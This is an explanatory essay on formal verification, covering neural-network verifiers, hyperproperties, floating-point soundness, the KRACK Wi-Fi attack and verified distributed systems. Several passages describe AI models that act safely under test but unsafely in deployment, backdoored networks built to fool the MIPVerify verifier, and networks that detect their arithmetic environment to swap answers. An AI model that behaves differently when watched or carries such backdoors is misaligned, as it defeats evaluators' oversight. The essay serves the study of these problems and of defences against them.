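Tools for larger networks therefore split on the *phases* of neurons. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or returns 0, and it is linear in each phase. Let x range from −1 to 1, where the triangle relaxation could only show that y is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x, and if x is at most 0, both terms are 0, so y is exactly 0 in both cases. With k neurons whose phase is uncertain, there are at most 2ᵏ cases. Once every phase is fixed, the network is linear and the tool can analyse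 it exactly. The procedure must therefore end, but with 300 such neurons the limit is too large to guarantee that it ends in a practical amount of time.

How long refinement takes depends on which neuron is split. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, point out that the usual rules for choosing the neuron ignore the spurious counterexample. In their example, the input to neuron A can range from −2 to 18 and the input to neuron B from −4 to 4. A rule that picks the widest range would split A. But at the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and the relaxation allows an output of up to 9, an error of 1. B's input is 0 and the relaxation allows an output of up to 2, an error of 2, so splitting B removes more of the error that caused the counterexample.

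Their tool scores neurons by this error and by their influence on the output, which makes branch-and-bound a refinement loop in the sense of Clarke and colleagues. On one deep image classifier, the tool needed an average of 8 branches, compared with 1,699 for a standard rule, but the average time fell only from 9.8 seconds to 7.1. On a wider network, the average rose from 33,533 branches to 52,884. A few very hard cases account for the rise, since the tool needed no more branches than the standard rule in 83% of cases.

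Some tools do not guarantee an answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, add to the computed bounds the assumption that the property fails. If the result is contradictory, the alarm was false. Otherwise, the assumption usually tightens the bounds, and the tool runs the analysis again. In a small example where one output must exceed another, the first analysis shows only that the difference is at least −0.5. The next shows that it is at least 0.25, which proves the property. The tool stops after a set number of rounds, even without an answer.

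### Where such verifiers stand

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. The top three, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, all combine bounds on the network's values with a search through cases. Li and colleagues (2026) still described α,β-CROWN as the state of the art and built their own method into it. In the 2025 competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and scored zero if it ran out of time, so a team with an unfinished loop had a strong reason not to guess.

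Time limits have shrunk since the early experiments. Queries about ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 organisers allowed 116 seconds per query. The networks have grown, to image classifiers with 19 convolutional layers, but they remain small by the standards of current AI. The α,β-CROWN team made an object detector easier to verify by replacing its main part with a much smaller network. A benchmark motivated by the safety of chatbots uses a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The verifier checks only this classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into the lists of numbers it takes as input.

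### What a pass leaves unexamined

All these tools add detail to the model in response to alarms about one chosen property, and they stop when the alarms stop. A passing result therefore ends the analysis when the model is at its most detailed. For the faulty traffic light, the tool separates green from yellow, finds nothing wrong with red and exits.

Alarms aren't the only source of detail in a model. Clarke and colleagues build their first abstraction from every condition in the program, so if the controller's code contains the test "is the light yellow?", the model separates green from yellow from the start. The fault therefore appears in the model sooner, but the tool still checks only whether the light turns red again.

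An engineer who read the refined model, with its three states and four arrows, would probably notice the arrow from green to red. But branch-and-bound on an image classifier may produce tens of thousands of cases, each with its own numerical bounds, and nobody would learn much from reading them.

The practical answer is to check more properties. The ACAS Xu benchmark has ten, and the verifier checks each separately. This protects against the faults that someone thought to list. The Fujitsu bug was discovered because it violated a property that someone had written down.

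### Refining on "unknown"

Grumberg describes a different loop, *three-valued refinement*, which returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Its abstract models have two kinds of arrow between abstract states. A *may* arrow means that at least one concrete state in the first has a step into the second, as in existential abstraction. A *must* arrow means that every concrete state in the first does. Basic facts can also be unknown. If "yellow" is in the vocabulary and "go" contains both green and yellow, then "yellow" is unknown in "go", and the tool doesn't have to split the state in advance.

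The must arrows already distinguish the two controllers:

| Abstract arrow | May, both controllers | Must, correct controller | Must, faulty controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| red → go | yes | yes | yes |
| go → go | yes | no | no |
| go → red | yes | no | yes |

The arrow from "go" to red is a must arrow in the faulty controller, where both green and yellow can lead to red, but not in the correct one, where only yellow leads to red.

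"True" and "false" both carry over to the concrete model, for a wider class of properties than the universal ones, so the tool has no counterexample to test. It refines only when the answer is "unknown", and it splits on the cause, which is either a fact with no definite value or a may arrow that is not a must arrow. For example, when the question is whether the light turns red only from yellow, the answer is "unknown" for both controllers because "go" could be either green or yellow. Splitting "go" into green and yellow changes the answer to "true" for the correct controller and "false" for the faulty one.

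Grumberg also uses the method on systems with several components. Each component alone serves as an abstraction of the whole system, and anything that depends on the other components comes out as "unknown". The tool then combines only the parts that affect the unknown answer. The drawback is that the method uses a less familiar kind of model, which needs its own checking algorithms.

Three-valued refinement shows when an abstraction lacks detail, where an ordinary abstraction might raise a false alarm or be unable to express the question. But someone still has to ask the relevant question. If the only question is whether red keeps recurring, the tool returns "unknown" for both controllers, splits "go", and then returns "true" for both.

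## Properties that an abstraction cannot carry over

A correctly built abstraction can have a property that the concrete model lacks, so an engineer can ask the right question about the abstraction and still get a wrong answer. This can't happen with claims about every run, like those in nearly all the examples so far, but it can happen when the question is whether people can always stop a dangerous system, whether it keeps a secret, or how often it fails.

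### Claims about every run

Grumberg gives the exact condition for a property to transfer. An abstract model *simulates* a concrete one if one can pair concrete states with abstract states so that:

1. The two starting states form a pair.
2. The states in a pair agree on every basic fact in the vocabulary.
3. If s and a form a pair and s has a step to t, then a has a step to some b that forms a pair with t.

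The *preservation theorem* is that every universal property of the abstract model then holds of the concrete model too. This is because every concrete run has a matching abstract run, as with the traffic light. Existential abstraction always meets the three conditions, because we can pair each concrete state with the abstract state that contains it.

Condition 3 works in one direction only, so the abstract model may have steps that no concrete state has. Extra steps make a claim about all runs harder to satisfy, so a claim that holds despite them can be trusted. But they make it easier to satisfy a claim that some run exists.

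### The stop button

Suppose a machine has three states. In *live*, it is running and its stop button works. In *dead*, it is running but a fault has disconnected the button. The third state is *stopped*. From *live*, the machine can keep running, stop or develop the fault. From *dead*, it can only keep running, and once stopped it stays stopped. The claim to check is that the machine can always be stopped, meaning that from every state it can reach, some run leads to *stopped*. This is false because the machine can reach *dead*.

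Suppose the engineer's vocabulary contains only "stopped", so that live and dead merge into one abstract state, "running". Existential abstraction produces arrows from running to itself, from running to stopped, and from stopped to itself. Every abstract state now has a path to stopped, so the checker reports that the machine can always be stopped. The abstraction does simulate the machine, but the arrow from running to stopped exists only because of live, and the checker relies on it for dead as well.

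Here the extra runs make an unsafe system look safe, the reverse of the earlier false alarms. An ordinary refinement loop wouldn't help, because it adds detail only after a check fails, and this check passed.

The fix is to use the two kinds of arrow from three-valued refinement. A may arrow means that at least one of the merged states can take the step, and a must arrow means that all of them can.

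| Abstract arrow | May | Must |
|---|---|---|
| running → running | yes | yes |
| running → stopped | yes | no |
| stopped → stopped | yes | yes |

A claim that some next step leads to a state with property p is true only if a must arrow leads to an abstract state where p is true. It is false only if every may arrow leads to a state where p is false. If neither condition holds, it is unknown. For claims about all next steps, "true" depends on the may arrows and "false" on a must arrow. The only arrow from running to stopped is a may arrow, so the answer for the stop button is "unknown". Separating live from dead changes the answer to "false".

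Grumberg's theorem for these models requires a *mixed simulation*, in which every concrete step has a matching "may" arrow, and every "must" arrow from an abstract state has a matching step from each concrete state paired with it. When both conditions hold, every definite answer, "true" or "false", carries over to the concrete model, including answers about what is possible.

If the engineer rewires the machine so that the button works in both running states, running → stopped becomes a must arrow and the answer is "true" without any splitting. But the method can give "unknown" even when the property is true. For example, a machine that has to lower its load before stopping can always be stopped, but it has no direct step to stopped while the load is up, so an abstraction that merges its running states gives "unknown". Merging an unreachable dead state into running would have the same effect.

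Proving that something is possible can be a useful sanity check on a model. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport asks why anyone would prove that a user can press q on a keyboard, when everyone knows that users can. He answers in a later note on the paper that the proof is about a mathematical model of the user and the machine, and that the model would be wrong if it made pressing q impossible.

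Computer Things gives a similar case, in which a property involving a "Retry" state holds trivially if the system can never reach that state. One can test for this by having a tool try to prove that Retry never occurs. A counterexample shows that Retry is reachable, although on an over-approximation the counterexample may be spurious. This test doesn't work for claims that something is *always* possible, which is the kind of claim the stop button requires. Neither Alloy nor TLA+, two well-known specification languages, supports possibility claims directly, although Lamport's paper gives a method for proving "always possibly" claims in the logic behind TLA+.

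### Secrets

Some requirements compare runs with each other. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives information flow, knowledge and robustness as examples. The robustness checks in earlier sections compared each run with one fixed label, so each run could be judged on its own. The broader claim that a small change to any image never alters the answer is about pairs of runs.

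*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general definition. An ordinary property P is a set of allowed traces, and a system with the set of traces T has the property if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* H is a set of allowed systems, each of them a set of traces, and the system has it if T ∈ H. Let T♯ be an over-approximation of T. If T♯ ⊆ P, then T ⊆ P, because T ⊆ T♯. But T♯ ∈ H does not imply T ∈ H.

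Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, with nothing to determine which. Its possible runs, written as pairs of secret and output, are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A programmer could implement this specification with a program that always outputs h, whose runs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The program reveals the secret every time, but it is still a correct *implementation refinement*, a system that does only what its specification permits, because the specification allows both runs.

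The same thing happens when an analyst abstracts the leaking program. If the abstraction keeps the range of each variable but not the link between the variables, it allows all four pairs and satisfies the policy.

*Generalised noninterference* is a security condition that fails to carry over in this way. It requires that for any two runs, the system also has a run with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. If we write each run as (secret input, public event), a system with runs (1, 1) and (0, 0) must also have the run (1, 0). The program violates the condition because it lacks this run, which the specification includes.

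*Observational determinism* does carry over. It requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to a public user continue to look the same. Deleting runs can't break this, because any two remaining runs already met the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *subset-closed* if, whenever it holds for a set of runs, it also holds for every subset. They prove that this includes every *safety hyperproperty*, one whose violations always show up in a finite number of finite observations. The drawback is that observational determinism also forbids harmless randomness. The specification with four runs fails it because the output varies even between runs that look the same to the user at the start.

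*Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives a test based on how the condition is written. A condition that refers only to "all runs" is preserved under refinement. If it also requires that some run "exists", it is guaranteed to carry over in general only when the two systems have exactly the same runs. The stop-button claim has this second form because it requires that, for every run and every moment in it, there exists a run that is the same up to that moment and later stops. For both secrets and stop buttons, the abstraction can contain the required run when the concrete model has none.

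### A correct stack that leaks

The failure in the toy secret-bit program also occurs in a published data structure. In *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, Attiya and Enea (2019) study a stack that several threads use at once. A stack is a pile of items where "push" puts an item on top and "pop" takes the top one off. In the *atomic* stack, which serves as the specification, each operation happens in a single step. The real stack keeps its items in an array, and a pop takes several steps. It first reads where the top of the array is, then searches downward until it finds an item.

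In their program, thread 1 pushes 0 and then pops, and thread 2 pushes 1 and then pops. After both pushes, thread 3 pushes 2 and then reads a secret bit. A *scheduler* decides which thread moves next and can see what has happened so far. The security condition is that no scheduler can make the item popped by thread 1 equal the secret in every run, and likewise for thread 2.

The atomic stack meets the condition. Suppose the scheduler lets the 0 go in before the 1. By the time anyone knows the secret, the 2 is on top. After that, a pop can return the 2, or the 1 if the other thread has taken the 2, but never the 0. Any earlier pop can't depend on the secret.

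With the array stack, the scheduler lets both pops read the top of the array and then pauses them. Thread 3 pushes the 2 and reads the secret. When the pops resume, they start below the 2, so they miss it, and whichever resumes first gets the 1 while the other gets the 0. The scheduler resumes thread 1 first if the secret is 1 and thread 2 first if it is 0, so thread 1 always ends up with the secret.

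Yet every single run of the array stack is one that the atomic stack could have produced, with both pops finished before the push of the 2. The leak is visible only when one compares runs, because the atomic stack would have had to settle who gets the 1 before the secret was known. (The condition is a narrow one. Even with the atomic stack, a scheduler could let thread 1 pop the 1 or the 2 depending on the secret. But it is enough to show that refinement can destroy a security guarantee.)

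### Stronger kinds of refinement

Attiya and Enea propose a stricter requirement, *strong observational refinement*. For every scheduler of a program that uses the real object, there must be a scheduler of the same program with the abstract object that produces exactly the same set of observable runs. The two sets therefore have the same hyperproperties. The paper connects this requirement with *forward simulation*, in which the abstract object has to match each concrete step as it happens, without knowing what comes later. The atomic stack can't do that for the array stack, but a looser abstract stack that keeps its items only partly in order can. A programmer can therefore still reason about secrets with an object simpler than the array stack, though not as simple as the atomic stack.

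Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* uses another approach, *pop-refinement*, in which a specification is a condition on whole programs and each refinement step narrows the set of acceptable programs. If every program in the original set keeps h secret, so does every program in a subset. The original specification would therefore have excluded the program that always outputs h.

Operating systems are harder, because they have to let some information through. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, give an example in which thread 1 may send messages to thread 2, but no information may flow back. One version of the send function returns an error when the receiver's queue is full. Thread 2 can then signal to thread 1 by emptying its queue or leaving it full. An ordinary refinement proof that compares only the contents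 of the queues accepts this version, because it ignores the returned error.

Their method requires that two concrete states look the same to a thread exactly when the matching abstract states do. Each concrete step must either change nothing any thread can see or correspond to a particular abstract step by the same thread. They applied the method to ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, and found that two covert channels known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore one. They then proved a corrected design secure and report that this took little more work than an ordinary refinement proof.

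### What happens to "eventually"

It is a common belief that abstraction preserves safety properties ("nothing bad happens") but never liveness properties ("something good eventually happens"). For the simulation defined at the start of this section, that is wrong. Condition 3 matches every concrete step with exactly one abstract step, so an endless concrete run has an endless abstract run beside it. If every abstract run eventually reaches red, so does every concrete run. Grumberg's theorem includes liveness explicitly. (Models of this kind usually give every state a next step, so a system that halts counts as repeating its last state forever, and the abstraction has to match that too.)

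Abstractions often fail to *prove* liveness. The abstract traffic light could stay on "go" forever, which raised a false alarm that red might never return. This is a loss of completeness, and the property would still have transferred if the proof had succeeded.

In a looser kind of simulation, called *stuttering* refinement, an internal step of the real system may correspond to no abstract step at all. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (2025) points out that this kind of refinement is often sufficient, since a real system seldom matches its specification step for step. But an endless series of internal steps then corresponds to an abstract run that has stopped advancing.

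Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) show that this matters in practice, using an operation that adds a number to a shared counter. In the abstract version, the operation takes one step and always finishes. In the real version, a thread reads the counter, tries to write the new value, and starts again if the write fails. In one published implementation of these read and write instructions, a read by another thread is enough to make the write fail, so two threads that keep taking turns to read can block each other forever. A forward simulation still exists, because all these steps are internal.

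The example contradicts a lemma by Attiya and Enea, who considered only finite runs and took any forward simulation to be enough for strong observational refinement. Derrick and colleagues repair the lemma by requiring a *progressive* forward simulation, in which some measure of the concrete state must decrease whenever a concrete step corresponds to no abstract step. The measure must be one that can't decrease forever, such as a non-negative whole number. This rules out endless internal activity, so the guarantee also holds for infinite runs.

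### Averages and probabilities

The faulty traffic light sometimes jumps from green straight to red. Its set of possible runs is the same whether it does so once a year or once a minute, so no abstraction of that set can show how often it happens. Lamport and Schneider note that claims about probability need a probability measure on the system, which specifies how likely its runs are. Without one, an over-approximation shows only one thing about frequency, that the events it excludes have probability zero, while an event it allows could have any probability.

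Averages have the same problem. Clarkson and Schneider describe a service whose mean response time across all runs must be less than a second. Suppose a specification allows one run that responds in 0.4 seconds and another that responds in 1.4. If the runs count equally, the mean is 0.9 seconds. An implementation that keeps only the slow run is a correct refinement, but its mean is 1.4 seconds. Requiring every response to take less than a second would carry over, because the limit applies to each run separately, and it would guarantee the mean. But it would also reject many services whose mean is acceptable.

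Refinement can change probabilities even when the randomness is in a part of the program that the refinement leaves unchanged. Suppose thread 3 in the stack example tosses a fair coin instead of reading a secret. No scheduler can make thread 1's item match the coin more than half the time with the atomic stack, but a scheduler can make it match every time with the array stack. Strong observational refinement prevents this, provided all the randomness comes from the program and not from the stack.

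### The same behaviour under test

Evaluators of AI models would like to know that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Let t be 1 in a test and 0 in ordinary use, let x be everything else the model receives, and let y be its response. The claim is then about pairs of runs:

if x = x′, then y = y′, whatever t and t′ are.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so x has to include the random numbers. Otherwise two runs could differ by chance.

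This is a secrecy condition in which the test is the secret. *Hypercontracts* (2021) analyses a circuit with the same kind of requirement, that the output may depend on a public input but not on a secret one, and notes that two runs are enough to refute it. The condition constrains every pair of runs but never requires a run to exist, so it is subset-closed, meaning that if it holds for a set of runs, it holds for every subset. It therefore holds for the model whenever it holds for an over-approximation of the model.

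Interval analysis can fail to prove that a network behaves the same in a test and in ordinary use, even when it does. If a network ignores t and its output always lies between 0 and 1, interval analysis gives [0, 1] for the output in both settings, so it can only show that the two outputs differ by at most 1. It has lost the link between the two runs, just as it lost the link between the two copies of ReLU(x) in the earlier example.

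The standard remedy is *self-composition*, which treats two copies of the system, running side by side, as one larger system. "The two outputs are equal" is then an ordinary property of each run of the larger system. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies are enough for any safety hyperproperty that k runs are enough to refute. The abstraction still has to record facts that relate the copies, such as "this number is the same in both".

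*Hypercollecting Semantics and its Application to Static Analysis of Information Flow* (Assaf, Naumann and colleagues, 2016) instead builds abstractions directly for hyperproperties. One of its analyses computes, for each variable, which starting values might influence it. If t is not listed for y, the analysis has proved that y does not depend on t. The list is an over-approximation, so a simple analysis of this kind would raise a false alarm about y = x + t − t. In a typical neural network, almost every input feeds into almost every later number, so such an analysis would nearly always list t.

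Suppose the abstraction drops t and merges each test state with its counterpart in ordinary use. The claim that testing makes no difference to the response cannot be stated without t, but an engineer can still state a stronger one, that each x leads to exactly one y. If the stronger claim holds of the abstraction, testing makes no difference, because any difference would appear as two values of y for the same x. But the stronger claim can fail even when testing makes no difference, if the abstraction also drops something else that affects the response, such as the random numbers.

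Suppose one model answers safely or unsafely at random, and another answers safely in every test and unsafely in ordinary use. If the abstraction drops both the random numbers and t, which records whether the model is being tested, the two models look identical, because each can answer any request either way. This is the secret-bit example again, with t in place of the secret bit h.

A weaker claim is that every response possible in ordinary use is also possible in a test. This claim requires certain runs to exist, so it can hold for an over-approximation and still be false of the real system. Even if it is true of the real system, the model could misbehave in one test in a million and in half of its ordinary conversations. To rule that out, the evaluator has to compare probabilities, which a list of possible behaviours does not include.

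## When the deployed system is not the model that was verified

A neural network verifier usually treats the network as a function on exact real numbers, but ordinary chips don't compute that function. They store most numbers in *floating point*, a format with a fixed number of significant digits, and round any result that needs more. Because the verifier rounds its own calculations, its verdict can be wrong even about the exact network, which breaks the first of the five premises. Rounding in the deployed network breaks the fourth premise, because a correct verdict about the exact network can still be wrong about the deployed one.

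### One sum with two answers

Double precision, a common floating-point format, has 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but just above that only the even ones. So 2⁵³ + 1 has to become either 2⁵³ or 2⁵³ + 2. If the computer rounds down, the value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ depends on the order of operations:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

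The correct answer is 1. (The usual rule, rounding to the nearest number, also gives 0 in the first line, because 2⁵³ + 1 lies exactly halfway and the rule settles this tie in favour of 2⁵³.)

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs, often hundreds of them, and software adds them in an order that suits the hardware. Graphics chips split a long sum among many processors and combine the partial sums. Even ten numbers can be grouped in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same, and each grouping may round differently. In an ordinary trained network, the results usually differ only in the last few digits. These differences are harmless unless the network is very close to changing its answer or somebody has designed it to magnify them.

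### Errors inside the verifier

The verifier MIPVerify should, in principle, answer every query about a ReLU network correctly. It turns each query into an optimisation problem and passes this to a general-purpose solver. The solver works in double precision and orders its operations by internal rules that are often trade secrets.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a small network that gives one answer for some inputs and a different answer for others. They ran the verifier MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of the network with each of three solvers, and every time it reported that no input changes the answer.

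They then added such a network to a classifier of handwritten digits as a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The query allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was more than enough to add the pattern to any image. MIPVerify should therefore have reported that the classifier could be wrong on 100% of the test images, but it reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the classifier without the backdoor.

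The fault here was in the tool. The backdoor worked in exact arithmetic as well as on the computer, so the verdict was wrong about the concrete model too.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The change either disables the backdoor for good or lets the verifier detect it, with about equal probability. In a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify found a violation for 98.3% of the images. An inspector can repeat the test with new random changes, or approve only the altered network. But the defence targets this particular attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

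### A mismatch of precision

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained two small classifiers in good faith, one on handwritten digits and one on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran both in single precision, which has only 24 binary digits, while MIPVerify's solver used double precision.

They took 32 images for each classifier, darkened each one until MIPVerify only just certified it, and searched for a permitted change that would alter the label when the network ran. They repeated this for five standard, mathematically equivalent implementations of convolution, the main operation in such classifiers. Of the 320 cases, 82 yielded an image that contradicted the certificate. Winograd convolution, a fast method, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while a plainer method on the same graphics chip failed in 8 of 64.

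The darkening put every image at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often certificates fail in ordinary use. CROWN, a less precise verifier that over-approximates the network, was less vulnerable to this error. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because the slack in its approximation, which causes false alarms, also kept it from certifying images so close to the edge.

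Jia and Rinard reject the easy fix of certifying the network for changes of up to 0.1 and promising safety only up to 0.09999. They argue that whoever supplies the network may be able to magnify the rounding error beyond any fixed margin. To demonstrate the danger, they designed a network that CROWN certified but that failed in all five implementations.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

The standard way for a verifier to control its own rounding errors is *directed rounding*, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact result always stays between them. Verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer in this way do not have the flaw that Zombori and colleagues exploited. In 2025, however, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity concluded that this is not enough for a deployed network.

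They distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the output of the exact network. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Let f be the exact network, let fₑ be the function that the hardware computes on a particular execution e, and let l and u be the verifier's bounds for some region of inputs. Then the two requirements are

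l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every input x in the region (theoretical), and

l ≤ fₑ(x) ≤ u for every such x and every possible execution e (practical).

The earlier sum shows that a verifier's interval can contain the exact answer but not the deployed network's output. Suppose a verifier with directed rounding computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ first and then adds 1. Nothing needs rounding, so its interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. A deployed network that adds in the other order returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the network's order, it would have bounded 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, giving a final interval of [0, 2], which contains both answers.

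A difference in precision has the same effect. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can come out as 0 in single precision but is exactly 1 in double precision, so a double-precision verifier returns the interval [1, 1].

Szász and co-authors proved that the methods verifiers currently use to achieve theoretical soundness, including interval analysis and its variants, do not guarantee practical soundness. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave well in one environment and swap its answers in another. All the tested verifiers were vulnerable to these networks.

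This case resembles that of the AI model that behaves differently under test, where the abstraction dropped the variable t. Here, the concrete model itself has no variable for the environment, so even a verifier that keeps every detail of the model cannot find behaviour that depends on the environment.

The experiment used networks built to deceive, so it doesn't show that honestly trained networks often fail like this. Zombori and colleagues observe that natural networks tolerate small numerical changes well. The risk is greatest when an authority certifies someone else's network, because the supplier may also control how it runs afterward.

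### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to verify the network for a stated environment. The bounds also cover the deployed network's rounding errors if the verifier uses directed rounding and performs the same operations in the same order and precision as that network. This works because each rounded result lies between the rounded-down and rounded-up ones. Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers specify which implementations their results apply to. A certificate for one implementation no longer applies when an engineer switches to a faster convolution method or a lower-precision chip. If the hardware doesn't fix the order of operations, the verifier has to cover every order that might occur, and Szász and colleagues argue that this makes verification much harder computationally.

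Exact arithmetic would remove the discrepancy if both the verifier and the deployed network used it. Exact solvers exist, but as of 2020 nobody had shown that they could handle the amount of calculation in a neural network. The verifier's preparatory calculations would also have to be exact. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

A more practical option is *fixed-point* arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole-number multiple of some small unit. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, as long as no intermediate result is too large for the machine. Jia and Rinard describe a version that works even on floating-point hardware. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every product of the two is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of those products. If the hardware's error is less than 1/512, rounding the computed sum to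 the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value, so the verifier and the network compute the same values. The drawback is that developers have to train and deploy a network with coarser numbers, and as of 2020 there was much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

Newer tools concentrate on theoretical soundness. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, a verifier that uses directed rounding on both CPUs and GPUs. PyRAT, an established verifier, offers it only on CPUs because its GPU library gives no control over rounding. Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four leading verifiers on nine small networks with known answers, allowing five minutes for each. They switched off the quick counterexample searches that most of these tools run first.

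| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly "safe" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with directed rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

JET made no mistakes, but it never proved a network safe. Its two correct answers were counterexamples in the smallest networks. Its guarantee is also only theoretical, since its intervals enclose the results of exact arithmetic. PyRAT made no errors on the CPU, but it timed out on eight of nine queries, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time spent repeatedly switching the rounding mode. α,β-CROWN made no errors on this family of networks in the 2025 verification competition, where it used different settings and ran its counterexample search. Nine networks are too few to rank the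 tools, but they are enough to show that a leading verifier can report an unsafe network as safe even when no one is trying to deceive it.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

Unchecked assumptions have caused the same trouble in ordinary software. In 2017, the WPA2 security standard protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, and this *handshake* produces a fresh secret key. The device then encrypts each packet with the key and a packet number, called a *nonce*, which must never repeat under the same key.

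According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, a 2005 proof by He, Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the handshake produces a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as nonces never repeat. But Vanhoef (2017) pointed out in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had proved that the combination was secure.

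The device installs the key when it receives the third message. Messages can get lost, so the access point sends the third one again if it gets no reply. A device that receives it twice installs the same key twice, and each installation resets the packet number to its starting value. An attacker can cause this by blocking the reply. The device then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used.

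The encryption combines each packet p with a stream of bits k that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two packets share a nonce, they share k:

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Here ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The stream k cancels out, so an attacker who knows or can guess the first packet can read the second. The attack never reveals the key, just as the 2005 proof guarantees.

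The model behind that proof left out key reinstallation. In such a model, a device that installs each key once looks the same as one that installs it again whenever the third message arrives, much as the two traffic light controllers looked the same once green and yellow had become "go". One could also say that the property was too narrow, since keeping the key secret does not guarantee that the messages stay secret. Vanhoef discovered the flaw by looking at code. He was double-checking some claims for another paper when he noticed the function call that installs the key in the OpenBSD operating system.

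Some devices departed even further from the model. The Wi-Fi standard suggested erasing the key from memory after its first installation. Software common on Linux and Android followed this advice, so the second time it installed an all-zero key, which anyone could use to decrypt the traffic. About half of all Android devices had this fault when Vanhoef announced the attack.

The first repairs were incomplete. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, showed that an attacker could still force devices to reinstall the key for group messages by combining the handshake with messages from Wi-Fi's power-saving mode. They called for a formal model of the standard. By 2020 there was one that included repeated nonces and the power-saving messages. The attacks appear in the model when the repairs are left out, and its builders proved that the keys stay secret once the repairs are added.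 The analysis took about twelve person-months, much of it spent working out what the standard required.

### Verified servers

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even when machines crash or messages are lost. The protocols for this are hard to program correctly, so researchers have written versions with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of these, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved layer that connects the verified code to the network and the operating system, or came from the proofs' assumptions about that layer. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

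They found no bugs in the protocols themselves, although they looked for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the search. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Those systems are far larger and have many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have worked for the part they covered.

Most of the other bugs came from assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. Verdi periodically saved its full state to disk, but it discarded the old copy before the new one was safe, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network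 has the properties stated in their model. That is correct, and it is also why the proof did not protect users on a real network. (An evaluation of an AI agent relies on the same kind of assumption when it takes the test environment to be sealed.)

One crash happened inside Verdi's verified code, whose proof did not cover memory use. A function that lists missing entries calls itself once for each entry, and each call uses memory. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the first one catch up.

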